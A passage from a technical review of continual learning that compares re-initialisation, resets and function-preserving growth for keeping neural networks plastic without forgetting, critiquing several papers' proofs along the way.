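3. It draws new incoming weights for that unit from the original starting distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero.

Step 2 temporarily protects the renewed unit because its utility is zero until its outgoing weights grow. In Prakash and colleagues' version, the protection lasts 100 steps.

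The zero outgoing weights limit the jump in output at the reset, because the next layer only loses the old unit's contribution. Suppose the absolute-value network has a third hidden unit, with input weights of 1, −1 and 0.5 and output weights of 0.99, 1 and 0.02. It still returns |x| exactly. Averaged over the four inputs, activity times outgoing weight is about 0.74 for the first unit, 0.75 for the second and 0.0075 for the third. Renewing the third unit changes the output for positive inputs from x to 0.99x, a mean squared error of about 0.0001. Renewing the first would leave 0.01x and an error of 1.23. If the third unit instead received a random outgoing weight of −0.6 and a new input weight of −0.7, the output for negative inputs would fall to 0.58|x| and the error would be 0.22.

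Gurbuz and Dovrolis found that activity in a network trained on handwritten digits was very uneven, with most units nearly inactive. Removing the most active units reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of other units. This explains why re-initialising a few little-used units reduces accuracy much less than re-initialising a whole layer, which also replaces the most active units.

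Prakash and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of every digit image in a new way. They found that a replacement rate of one in a million per step worked best. With 1,000 units per layer and 60,000 steps per task, that replaces about 60 units in each layer during each task. Over 800 tasks this adds up to about 48,000 replacements per layer, although busy units may never be replaced. The method kept the network plastic in this test, in Continual ImageNet and in a simulated walking robot whose floor friction kept changing, but not on the growing set of CIFAR-100 classes.

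### An idle unit may hold an old skill

The utility score depends on the network's current data. With a decay rate of 0.99, activity from before a task boundary accounts for less than 1% of the score 500 steps later, so a unit that only an old task uses looks idle.

The original two-unit absolute-value network shows how re-initialising parts of a network can go wrong. If task B has the same correct answers as task A but contains only positive inputs, the network already solves it. The second hidden unit outputs zero on every example of task B, so neither the unit nor its output weight receives a gradient. The network can therefore still handle negative inputs after any amount of ordinary training on task B.

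Continual backpropagation assigns a utility close to zero to the hidden unit that responds to negative inputs, and re-initialises it. The network's output for −2 and −1 becomes zero and the error on task A rises to 1.25, while the loss on task B stays the same. All of the forgetting in this example therefore comes from re-initialisation, which is meant to counter the loss of plasticity. If the unit's new input weight is positive, both hidden units ignore negative inputs, and retraining only the output weights cannot restore the correct outputs for them.

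ReDo, a related method from 2023, re-initialises units whose activity is far below their layer's average, and it has the same limitation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect this kind of re-initialisation to make forgetting worse, because it erases parts of the network that the current task does not need. They suggest computing the utility from old data as well as new and combining it with replay, but did not test this.

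### Units or single weights

Re-initialising one unit is a large change in a small layer, replacing a tenth of the features at once if the layer has ten units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore proposed selective weight re-initialisation, which works on individual connections. At regular intervals, it ranks the weights in each layer by $|w \cdot g|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the current loss with respect to the weight $w$, and re-initialises those far below the layer's average.

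The product $w \cdot g$ estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, but the method gives the weight a new nonzero value. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 1 has a utility of 0.01, yet changing it to 0.1 moves the loss by about 0.09. Renewing a whole unit avoids this disturbance because the unit's new outgoing weights are zero. Setting the chosen weights to zero would disturb the network less, but networks treated this way lost plasticity.

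The comparison used 1,000 Permuted MNIST tasks and averaged results over 30 runs. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, re-initialising units and re-initialising weights both worked. With ten units per layer, accuracy dropped after the first few tasks and then levelled off with the methods that re-initialise units, while re-initialising weights kept it stable.

Renewing units also did worse in networks with layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average from each unit's value and divides by the standard deviation. A likely reason is that zero outgoing weights no longer isolate the renewed unit. Suppose three units have values 4, 2 and 0, which normalise to 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If new incoming weights change the last value from 0 to 3, the normalised values become 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The middle unit's output has changed even though its weights are the same. This matters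 in practice because layer normalisation is standard in language models.

The results were weaker on a vision transformer. The researchers added five CIFAR-100 classes at a time and kept the old ones in the data. Without any re-initialisation, the network ended almost ten points below one trained from scratch. A small change to the layer normalisation reduced the gap to four points. Also re-initialising weights narrowed the gap further but did not close it, and re-initialising units made training unstable on the last task.

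### Changing every weight a little

Ash and Adams's own remedy, shrink-and-perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor $s$ below one and adds a little random noise. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, the shrinking alone multiplies every output by $s^L$. This makes a classifier less confident but leaves its ranking of the classes unchanged, so only the noise can change its answers. This does not hold exactly in networks with bias terms.

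Halving all four weights of the two-unit absolute-value network gives 0.25|x|. If the noise then moves the input weights to 0.6 and −0.55 and the output weights to 0.45 and 0.6, the network returns 0.27x for positive inputs and 0.33|x| for negative ones. The error is large, but one hidden unit still responds only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones, so refitting the output weights restores |x| exactly.

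How far to shrink and how much noise to add is a matter of tuning. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace this choice with an optimisation problem. They look for the weight matrix closest to the trained matrix W among those whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

$$\min_{\tilde W}\ \lVert W-\tilde W\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde W^{T}\tilde W = I$$

Han and colleagues choose the new weights $\tilde W$ to minimise the sum of squared differences from the old weights $W$, subject to the constraint $\tilde W^{T}\tilde W = I$. They prove that a smaller sum puts a tighter limit on how much the features can change, and that the constraint favours smoother curvature and fewer idle units. The solution is $\tilde W = W(W^{T}W)^{-1/2}$, which a few rounds of matrix multiplication can approximate in less than 1% of training time. The new matrix keeps the directions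 that $W$ picks out and equalises their strengths. If $W$ multiplies one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 0.1, $\tilde W$ multiplies both by 1, so a signal that the old weights nearly suppressed becomes ten times stronger.

The table applies the different changes to the absolute-value network.

| Change | Error right after | Error after the best refit of the output weights |
|---|---|---|
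| Redraw all weights, three hidden units | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| Shrink by half and perturb | 1.23 | 0 |
| FIRE | 0.63 | 0 |
| Renew the least-used of three units | 0.0001 | 0 |

The example favours FIRE, because both hidden units matter equally and FIRE only rescales them. On real images, Han and colleagues trained networks in ten stages, starting with a tenth of the data and adding another tenth each time. Redrawing all the weights sharply reduced accuracy just after each reset. Shrink-and-perturb avoided this drop but finished with lower accuracy than FIRE, which had little or no drop and matched or beat the best alternatives.

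Methods that re-initialise individual units, including continual backpropagation and ReDo, did poorly overall in these tests. The tests pose a different problem from Permuted MNIST, so the two sets of results need not conflict. Re-initialising idle units mainly helps a network fit its training data, and Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this brings only limited gains on unseen images.

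### Resets in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data by acting in an environment, so the data shift as its behaviour changes. Many algorithms also train the agent to match its own changing predictions. As a result, its plasticity can decline even when the task stays the same. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting part or all of the agent's network at regular intervals while keeping its replay buffer, the store of past experience on which it trains.

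A full reset erases the agent's skill, and training on the replay buffer rebuilds it only if the agent trains enough between resets. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, tested full resets on four simulated control tasks. With one gradient step per action, performance collapsed almost immediately, and on two of the tasks, results over the whole run were worse than without resets.

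AltNet keeps two networks, one that acts and one that trains on the shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the acting network gets new random weights and the two switch roles. With one gradient step per action, they switch every 100,000 actions, so each network has trained for that long before it acts. An earlier method, Resets with Deep Ensembles, also resets one of several networks at a time but lets a newly reset network influence the agent's actions. The table gives the average area under the learning curve over the four tasks, with ten runs each, where higher is better.

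| Method | One gradient step per action | Four gradient steps per action |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 430 | 409 |
| Full resets of a single network | 467 | 565 |
| Resets with Deep Ensembles | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

The extra network does not explain the advantage, since shrinking both until together they matched a single ordinary one gave nearly the same results.

AltNet keeps the jump caused by a reset from affecting behaviour in the environment, but doesn't make the jump smaller. The reset network still loses everything it had learned and can recover it only by training on the buffer. After two swaps, neither network would have any of the earlier weights, so in a sequence of different tasks, an early skill would survive only as long as the buffer kept examples of it.

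### Language models

Full resets look much worse when much of the old knowledge is still useful. Han and colleagues trained a small language model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of Wikipedia and general web text. Re-initialising all its weights before the second stage gave worse results than continuing to train the existing ones, even though the model had already lost some plasticity. FIRE helped most, including after the longest first stage.

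Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned language models on school mathematics, then Python exercises, then general questions, with 20 passes over each. Plasticity declined only slightly, but the decline became clear after a much longer run on about 100 million tokens (word fragments) from PubMed, a database of medical research. Models from later in that run were slower to learn the same three kinds of task, but no slower to learn more PubMed text.

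They trace part of this to the output layer. Let $g$ be the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities, and let $w$ be the output weights. The hidden layers receive the learning signal $w^{T}g$, so the ratio $\lVert w^{T}g\rVert^2 / \lVert g\rVert^2$ measures how strongly the output layer passes an error back. During the PubMed run, the ratio fell for the other tasks but not for PubMed. Restoring the output layer to its values from before the run recovered part of the lost learning speed, and also restoring the last four layers added only a little. Restoration helped more where the ratio had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

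The restored values came from the model's original training, so restoring them is not a random re-initialisation. But the hidden layers had changed since then, so the old output layer may fit them badly. The experiment does not show how much medical knowledge the model lost when the layer was restored.

### Missing scores for old tasks

Most research on plasticity likewise does not measure how much a network forgets when it can no longer train on old tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues test only the current permutation in their digit experiments and keep all old classes in the data in their image experiments. Han and colleagues assume that past data remain available, and they define stability as closeness to the old weights, not accuracy on old tasks. AltNet's agents train on one task throughout. Prakash and colleagues' code for Permuted MNIST has an option to test earlier tasks, but it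 is off by default.

In their Continual ImageNet experiments, Dohare and colleagues set the last layer's weights to zero at the start of every task. This reduces accuracy on the previous pair of classes to chance before training begins, whatever happens in the hidden layers, so measuring forgetting would require a probe of those layers. Every method in the comparison gets this partial reset, including the supposedly untreated baseline. When Prakash and colleagues removed the reset to make the comparison fairer, plain training still lost plasticity.

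Few studies measure both plasticity and forgetting. In 2024, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood proposed a method that addresses both loss of plasticity and forgetting by making smaller changes to useful units and larger, noisier ones to the rest. Ren, Deng and colleagues measure both plasticity and forgetting, but in separate experiments without a reset. After they fine-tuned one model on 50,000 mathematics problems, the share of its multiple-choice answers that ignored an instruction to reply with a single letter rose from 11.4% to 63.7%, while the share it got right fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%. These figures come from ordinary training, so they don't show how much forgetting a reset causes.

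### Protecting old units before redrawing the rest

In NISPA, Gurbuz and Dovrolis re-initialise the unfrozen connections at each task boundary to preserve plasticity, because units left over from one task start the next with a bias that hinders learning. They also test the network on every old task.

While the old task's data are still available, the method selects the smallest set of units in each layer that accounts for a chosen fraction of the layer's total activity on that task, and it freezes their incoming connections. This avoids the weakness of continual backpropagation in the absolute-value example, because both units are active on task A and the method would freeze both before task B began. Frozen units receive no input from redrawn ones, so the redraw causes no jump on old tasks, as long as the network knows which task each image belongs to and uses that task's output units.

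Gurbuz and Dovrolis tested 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. NISPA averaged 75.9% over all the tasks at the end, against 71.0% for elastic weight consolidation, which had ten times as many trainable weights. On most of the tasks, NISPA matched a separate network of the same density trained on that task alone. Comparison with a single-task network measures retention and plasticity together, because accuracy on a task can fall short through poor learning or later forgetting. NISPA's frozen units cannot change, so most of any shortfall must come from poor learning. In a separate test, NISPA learned photographs of clothing poorly after four tasks of handwritten digits and letters.

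In the class-incremental setting, all classes share one output layer. Gurbuz and Dovrolis leave this layer unfrozen here and train it on a small store of old examples so that it does not favour the new classes. Redrawing every unfrozen weight would no longer be harmless, because it would erase the connections that turn the frozen features into answers for all the old classes. The network would have to relearn them from the small store at every task boundary. With 100 stored images per class, this version averaged 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80% for a network trained on all the classes together. With ten per class, it averaged 38%.

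Each new task freezes more units, leaving fewer to re-initialise. Gurbuz and Dovrolis leave open how to unfreeze some units once too few trainable ones remain.

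## Whether a fixed network runs out of capacity

Like NISPA, other networks of fixed size might run out of room for new tasks, though less visibly. Some researchers conclude that engineers must keep changing the architecture as tasks arrive. This conclusion is hard to test because researchers use the word "capacity" for several quantities that can change independently.

### Four meanings of capacity

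Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, distinguishes three meanings of "capacity". In papers on enlarging networks, it usually means the number of parameters (the weights and any other trainable numbers). In papers on plasticity, it means the ability to keep learning. Theorists of continual learning often use it to mean the ability to fit all the tasks at once, which depends on the lowest total loss that any setting of the weights can reach.

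Lok adds the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can move the network's outputs. This number is the rank of the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that parameter increases.

The two-weight network, with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, has a value for each.

| Meaning of capacity | In the two-weight network |
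|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2 |
| Ability to keep learning | It learns a new example equally fast from any starting weights |
| Ability to fit all tasks at once | The lowest total loss on tasks A and B is 0, at weights (0, 2) |
| Independent directions of output change | 2 on the examples of A and B, whatever the weights |

Training on B after A makes the network forget A, yet every entry in the table is the same as before.

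### The argument for changing the architecture

The argument has three premises:

1. Tasks keep drifting, so each one differs from those before it.
2. If tasks keep drifting, the accumulated loss of a network with a fixed architecture grows without limit.
3. Changing the architecture can hold that loss down.

Engineers should therefore change the architecture as tasks arrive. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (Chakraborty and Raghavan, 2025) offers a proof that the loss grows, and Hahn and Raghavan offer a proof that changing the architecture helps. Krishnan Raghavan of Argonne National Laboratory is an author of both papers.

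Many applications probably involve some drift, but drift alone does not make a network fail. Suppose task $k$ is to output the absolute value of the inputs $-k$ and $k$. Each task's inputs lie one unit further from zero than the last task's, and the sequence can continue indefinitely. The absolute-value network with two hidden units solves all of these tasks with the same four weights. Failure depends on whether the tasks conflict, meaning that no single setting of the weights can satisfy them all.

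### The claim that accumulated loss must grow

Chakraborty and Raghavan define capacity through the loss on all the tasks so far. In slightly simplified notation, let $L_i$ be the loss on task $i$, and let $\gamma_i$ be weights that keep the total bounded:

$$J_k(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i L_i(w)$$

They write $\epsilon_k$ for the smallest value that $J_k$ can take. For a sequence of $K$ tasks, the capacity at task $k$ is then

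$$C_k = \sum_{i=k}^{K}\max(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_i)$$

A large value is bad, so a network whose capacity "diverges" in this sense is getting worse, although the word suggests the opposite.

The sum also grows when the network's performance does not get worse. Suppose the best weights leave a loss of 0.01 on each task and every $\gamma_i$ is 1. Then $\epsilon_k$ is $0.01k$, and $C_1$ is 0.55 for 10 tasks and 50.5 for 100, although the network does as well on the hundredth task as on the first. Growth in this sum therefore does not imply Chakraborty and Raghavan's conclusion that divergence eventually makes a model unusable.

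The proof has a more basic problem, which is a sign error. A first-order approximation gives an upper bound of the form $C_{k+1} - C_k \le S$, where S is a positive number built from the sizes of the changes in the weights and the data, and the sensitivity of the loss to each. Chakraborty and Raghavan multiply both sides by −1 and write $C_k - C_{k+1} \ge S$, but the correct result is $C_k - C_{k+1} \ge -S$. The corrected inequality is useless, because $C_k - C_{k+1}$ is a maximum of losses and so is never negative. Both of their divergence theorems start from the incorrect inequality.

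Restoring the sign is not enough to fix the theorems, because their assumptions are also very strong. One is that the gradient of the accumulated loss at the best weights stays above a fixed positive size, but at an ordinary minimum the gradient is zero. Another is that the loss always responds to a change in the data at some minimum rate, which is false for the drifting absolute-value tasks because their loss stays at zero. Excluding such cases in advance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The printed lower bound also conflicts with the definition, because it grows with the square of the number of tasks, while $C_k$ can grow at most in proportion to that number if $J_k$ is bounded.

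### What their experiments show

Loss rose with drift in the experiments. In one, a small network learned 20 sine waves in turn, with replay. Each wave's height and frequency exceeded the previous wave's by a fixed amount, set between 0.0001 and 0.1. The accumulated loss stayed near zero for the smallest shifts and rose quickly for the largest. A penalty on the weights slowed the rise.

The largest experiment used language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters. Each trained on encyclopedia text, then code, then scientific papers, then books, for 12,000 steps per source. In one version, a fifth of the training text in each later stage was replayed from earlier sources. The loss tended to rise as sources accumulated, with or without replay, and the larger model had lower loss throughout.

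For comparison, Chakraborty and Raghavan trained the same architectures on a mixture of all four sources for 48,000 steps, the same total as in the sequential training. On held-out text, the 8-million-parameter model trained on the mixture always had a lower loss than the ones trained in sequence. A fixed network of that size could therefore have done better, and the shortfall came from the order of training. The held-out text was general web text, not text from the earlier sources, so the losses are weak evidence of how much of the encyclopedia text or the code the models forgot.

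### The claim that changing the architecture helps

Hahn and Raghavan take the divergence theorem as their starting point. They describe networks as members of a Sobolev space, a collection of functions whose derivatives up to some order are well behaved, so that networks of different shapes belong to one space. Their main step splits the change in accumulated loss from one task to the next into parts due to the data, the weights and the architecture. Let $J_\tau$ be the accumulated loss at task τ. Their Lemmas 10 and 11 then amount to

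$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}(J_\tau - J_{\tau+1}) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\left(M\delta - S_w - S_\psi\right)$$

M is the largest possible loss and δ measures how much the data change. $S_w$ is the squared sensitivity of the loss to the weights, summed over the data so far, and $S_\psi$ is the same sum for the architecture. Lemma 10 covers a fixed architecture and has no $S_\psi$ term. According to Theorem 12, changing the architecture lowers the right-hand side because $S_\psi$ is positive, and so can bring the left-hand side below any chosen threshold ε.

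But lowering an upper limit on a quantity doesn't necessarily lower the quantity. If one network's value is below 10 and another's is below 8, the first could be 2 and the second 7. The proof concludes only that a new architecture "may be able to achieve" the threshold, and it doesn't show that $S_\psi$ is large enough.

The left-hand side is also the wrong quantity to limit, because an upper limit on it restricts only how far the loss can fall. With a fixed architecture, its middle terms cancel, leaving the loss at the start minus the loss at the end. If forgetting raises the accumulated loss from 0.1 to 5.1, this difference is −5, which is below every positive threshold. Read literally, Theorem 12 states that if a fixed network's loss falls by at least ε, some other architecture would make it fall by less. An architecture that increased the loss would satisfy the theorem. An earlier result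 in the paper uses the absolute value of the change, which would limit a rise as well as a fall, but the lemmas leave it out.

The proofs of both lemmas also use the wrong sign for the training step. They set the changes in the weights and the architecture equal to the gradients, which is a step uphill, whereas training subtracts the gradients. With the usual sign and a learning rate η, the right-hand side becomes $M\delta + \eta S_w + \eta S_\psi$ for each task. Changing the architecture would then raise the limit on how far the loss can fall. This is closer to what Hahn and Raghavan want, but a higher limit does not guarantee any improvement.

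Finally, $S_\psi$ requires a derivative with respect to the architecture. The number of units in a layer is a whole number, so it cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Hahn and Raghavan use weak derivatives, which extend ordinary derivatives to functions with corners, but these still need a quantity that varies continuously. They later write, about a related equation, that derivatives cannot measure the exact effects of architecture. Even if this derivative existed, the first-order approximation would fail if the new network started from random weights, because the change would be too large. Widening the absolute-value network and redrawing its weights raised its error from 0 to 2.40.

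A later result, Theorem 14, bounds how much the total loss can vary if the architecture satisfies an equation in which the effect of the transferred weights offsets the effect of the drift. The theorem does not prove that any architecture satisfies this equation.

### What remains of the argument

A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting the outgoing weights of its extra units to zero. The lowest accumulated loss the wider network can reach is therefore never higher than the narrower network's, and it can be much lower when tasks conflict.

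Suppose the two-weight network has a third task, with input (0, 1) and correct output 0. Task B requires $w_1 = 0$, the new task requires $w_2 = 0$, and task A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so the network doesn't have the capacity to fit all three. The best compromise is (2/3, 2/3), which is wrong by 2/3 on every task. Adding one hidden ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with an output weight of 2, solves all three tasks if $w_1$ and $w_2$ are zero.

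A network that had this unit from the beginning could reach the same solution. The argument therefore supports using a large enough network but does not show that the network must change between tasks. An engineer might still prefer to enlarge it later, because nobody knows the final size in advance or because a large network takes too much compute to run from the start. Hahn and Raghavan's experiments cannot show whether the change is necessary, since they did not include a fixed network of the final width.

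### Fixed architectures that forget less

Some fixed architectures forget far less than others. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained a range of networks sequentially on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, in the task-incremental setting, with no protection for old tasks. The plain convolutional networks in the table have three layers, and the wide ResNets have more filters in each layer than standard ResNets.

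| Network | Parameters (millions) | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting | Accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, narrowest | 0.3 | 62.2% | 12.6 | 74.1% |
| Plain convolutional, 16 times wider | 26.9 | 76.8% | 4.7 | 81.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 45.0% | 36.8 | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 56.2% | 9.5 | 67.8% |
| Wide ResNet, 10 layers | 7.7 | 56.8% | 31.7 | 86.7% |
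| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 36.7 | 49.3% | 35.8 | 82.5% |

The smallest network here finished 13 points ahead of the largest, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to retention. The last two columns also show a trade-off between plasticity and retention. A 2025 paper by Aojun Lu and colleagues examined how architecture affects this trade-off. Wide ResNets learned each new task best and then lost much of it. The two sides of the trade-off were more evenly matched on ten tasks of 100 ImageNet classes each. The widest plain network forgot only 2.8 points but learned each task to 70.3% accuracy, while a wide ResNet forgot 21.7 points after learning to 85.8%. The plain network's final average was 67.8%, and the ResNet's was 63.2%.

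Extra width and extra depth affected forgetting differently. On rotated digits, a network with two hidden layers of 512 units forgot 29.6 points, while one with eight layers of 256 units forgot 32.1, though both had about 0.7 million parameters. Doubling a plain convolutional network from three layers to six raised its forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 8.7 to 12.4 points. ResNet-18 averages each feature over the whole image before the output layer, and removing that step let plain training match replay with 1,000 stored examples.

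An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that wide networks without replay could match or beat a network 32 units wide that replayed 125 or 250 examples. According to the paper, this is partly because each weight in a wide network moves less during training, and partly because the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular.

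### How far width can help

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, extended the range of widths to 65,536 units per layer, from about 2,000 in earlier work. Forgetting kept falling as networks widened, but by less and less. They also derived a limit on how far the outputs for an old task can drift. Leaving out factors for the sizes of the inputs and weights, and for the share of units in use, the limit is proportional to

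$$n\,D\,2^{D}\,W^{-\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks learned since, $D$ the number of layers, and $W$ the width. The derivation assumes that the relative change in each layer's weights during training shrinks as $W^{-\beta}$. Guha and Lakshman did not prove this but measured it, and found β of about 0.31 on rotated digits and 0.12 on rotated pictures of clothing.

Halving the limit on forgetting takes a network about 9 times as wide if β is 0.31, and more than 300 times as wide if β is 0.12. Since the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, even the smaller increase requires about 86 times as many of them. The limit also grows in proportion to the number of later tasks, which fits the worry that a fixed network eventually runs out of capacity over a long sequence. But it is only an upper limit, so actual forgetting could level off well below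 it.

A network's starting weights can matter more than its size. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million photographs, then trained them on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first half, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Over ten tasks from CIFAR-100, the larger network lost 1.8% per task on average. ResNets trained from scratch showed no clear benefit from being larger. Pretrained ResNets forgot less than those trained from scratch, even when the researchers stopped training the pretrained ones early on the first task so that both kinds began the second with equal accuracy.

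A fixed network can also use replay. Lok describes the need for growth as contested and cites a 2024 paper by Adam Ibrahim and colleagues, on continued pretraining of large language models, as evidence that replay can control forgetting without growth.

### New room to learn in a network that forgets

If forgetting came from a shortage of independent directions for change, adding directions and keeping them should prevent it. Lok tested this on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had 253 million parameters in 12 layers and had been trained on Wikipedia text. Lok added 36 layers after the original ones, bringing the total to 857 million parameters. Each new layer had a gate, a single number that controls how much the layer contributes. All the gates started at zero, so the enlarged network at first gave exactly the same outputs as the original.

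At that moment, the only new parameters that can affect the outputs are the 36 gates, because a gate of zero cancels everything its layer computes. The other 604 million or so have no effect until the gates move away from zero. Lok measured the rank of the gates' part of the Jacobian, using the network's scores for every possible next token at 256 positions in a text, and found that it was 36. When Lok disabled a quarter, half or three quarters of the new layers, the rank fell to 27, 18 or 9.

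Lok then trained the enlarged network on books and, in some runs, on computer code afterwards. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 28 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. Lok ran each condition three times.

| Training after the enlargement | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Added directions before and after |
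|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 | 36 and 36 |
| Books, then code | Books | 28 | 437–481 | 36 and 36 |
| All weights trained on a conflicting objective, with replay | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 126–128 | 36 and 36 |

The rise from 28 to 481 is the worst of the three runs on books and code, and it was measured on the books, not on the Wikipedia text that the original network knew. Lok froze the original layers and trained only the new layers and their gates. The results table notes this only for the run on books, but the set-up description applies it to all the runs that test whether the added directions persist. The added layers had therefore learned the books, and training them on code overwrote that learning, which is ordinary forgetting within the layers that were supposed to provide new capacity.

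Freezing the original weights did not preserve performance on Wikipedia text either. Perplexity rose from 25.9 to about 93 because every signal now passed through the new layers before reaching the output.

Lok compared the output changes that the gates could produce after training on books with those they could produce after training on code. The typical angle between the two sets was about 86 degrees, close to what two random sets would give. The network could still change its outputs in 36 ways, but they were mostly different ones.

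The two-weight network shows why keeping the same rank does not prevent forgetting. Its Jacobian on the examples of A and B has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which do not depend on the weights, so the rank is 2 both when the network answers task A correctly and after it has forgotten the answer. Rank measures how many independent ways the outputs can change, so a network can lose everything it has learned without losing any of its capacity to learn.

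Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, seem to find the opposite. In four kinds of network trained on sequences of digits and small photographs, they report that forgetting is strongly related to falling effective rank, which counts directions according to their strength. For example, a matrix that acts with strengths of 1 and 0.01 in two directions has rank 2 but an effective rank of only about 1.06. In Lok's runs, the effective rank of the gate directions barely moved, from about 29 to about 31. The results need not conflict, because Zhu and Jin measured the networks' weights and activity, while Lok measured how the outputs respond to the gates. Zhu and Jin's correlation also does not establish the cause, since long training on a narrow new task could both overwrite old skills and reduce the variety of a network's activity.

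Part of Lok's result is less secure. Thirty-six directions among almost 13 million output values would usually be independent of one another, so keeping all 36 is not a demanding test. Lok also reports that the added directions lie outside anything the old weights could produce, but tested this only against random samples of at most 1,024 old directions. The old network has about 20 times as many parameters as there are output values in the test, so its full set of directions might well cover every possible change to those values. If so, the growth added no new directions on that text, at least to first order. The conclusion about forgetting does not depend on this, because it needs only one case in which the count stays the same and the skill disappears. Lok provides several, though all of them come from a single original network and none uses a method such as elastic weight consolidation.

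## Enlarging a network without changing what it computes

An engineer can enlarge a network without losing any of its old skill at the task boundary. Function-preserving growth adds weights in such a way that, at the moment of enlargement, the outputs stay the same on every input. Write the old network as $f(x;\theta)$ and the new one as $g(x;\theta')$. The engineer has to choose the new weights θ′ so that

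$$g(x;\theta') = f(x;\theta) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The boundary jump is then zero on every old task. The engineer needs no old data for this, because the equality holds for every input.

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) proposed enlarging a trained network without changing what it computes as a way to speed up experiments. Engineers often train a long series of networks on one problem, each a little larger than the last, and they normally start each one from random weights. Older methods also enlarged trained networks. Cascade correlation (1990), for example, added hidden units one at a time and froze the existing ones, but performance dipped after each addition until the new unit had adapted.

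### Three constructions

A layer with weights W and activation function s (for example ReLU) turns an input h into s(Wh). The next layer, with weights W′, computes W′s(Wh) before applying any activation function of its own.

The simplest way to widen the first layer is to give the new units zero outgoing weights. Their incoming weights R can have any values:

$$W \to \begin{bmatrix} W \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W' \to \begin{bmatrix} W' & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

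The next layer now receives W′s(Wh) plus zero times s(Rh), which is what it received before.

Another way is to duplicate existing units. Suppose a unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. Replace it with k copies that all keep w, and give each copy outgoing weights v/k. Together the copies contribute

$$k \cdot \frac{v}{k}\, s(w \cdot h) = v\, s(w \cdot h)$$

which is the contribution of the original unit. Chen and colleagues call this Net2WiderNet. Their algorithm picks at random which units to copy, so some units can end up with more copies than others.

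The third construction adds a whole block to a residual network. The new block computes

$$x + \alpha F(x)$$

where F(x) is the block's correction to its input x, and the gate α starts at zero, as in Lok's enlarged Transformer.

In a network without residual blocks, a new layer has to reproduce its input exactly. Net2DeeperNet, the other method of Chen and colleagues, inserts a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. This works for ReLU units, because applying ReLU a second time changes nothing. It fails for the logistic sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5 and, applied again, turns 0.5 into 0.62. In 2016 Wei and colleagues published a related family of methods called network morphism. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes network morphism as a way to move smoothly from a trained network to a larger architecture while keeping its function.

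The absolute-value network has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. The table shows the difference the new weights make when a third hidden unit is added in several ways.

| Third hidden unit | Its input weight | Output weights of the three units | Error right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.5 | 1, 1, −0.6 | 0.1125 |
| Zero outgoing weight | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the first unit, output weights not halved | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
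| Copy of the first unit, output weights halved | 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0 |

With the random unit, the output for positive inputs falls from x to 0.7x. That error is much smaller than the 2.40 from redrawing every weight, because the two trained units are still in place.

Transformers have more dimensions to enlarge than a plain network. Each layer has an attention part, in which several heads each compute how much every token contributes to the others, and a feed-forward part, which applies a small two-layer network to each token. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, give exact rules for six changes:

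- wider feed-forward parts
- more attention heads
- longer head outputs
- longer keys and queries, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores
- a longer hidden vector, the one that passes from layer to layer
- more layers

All six rules set some of the new weights to zero. The rule for adding a layer, for example, sets the output weights of both parts of the layer to zero. Engineers can combine the changes, or apply them to only some layers.

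### The condition for widening a layer

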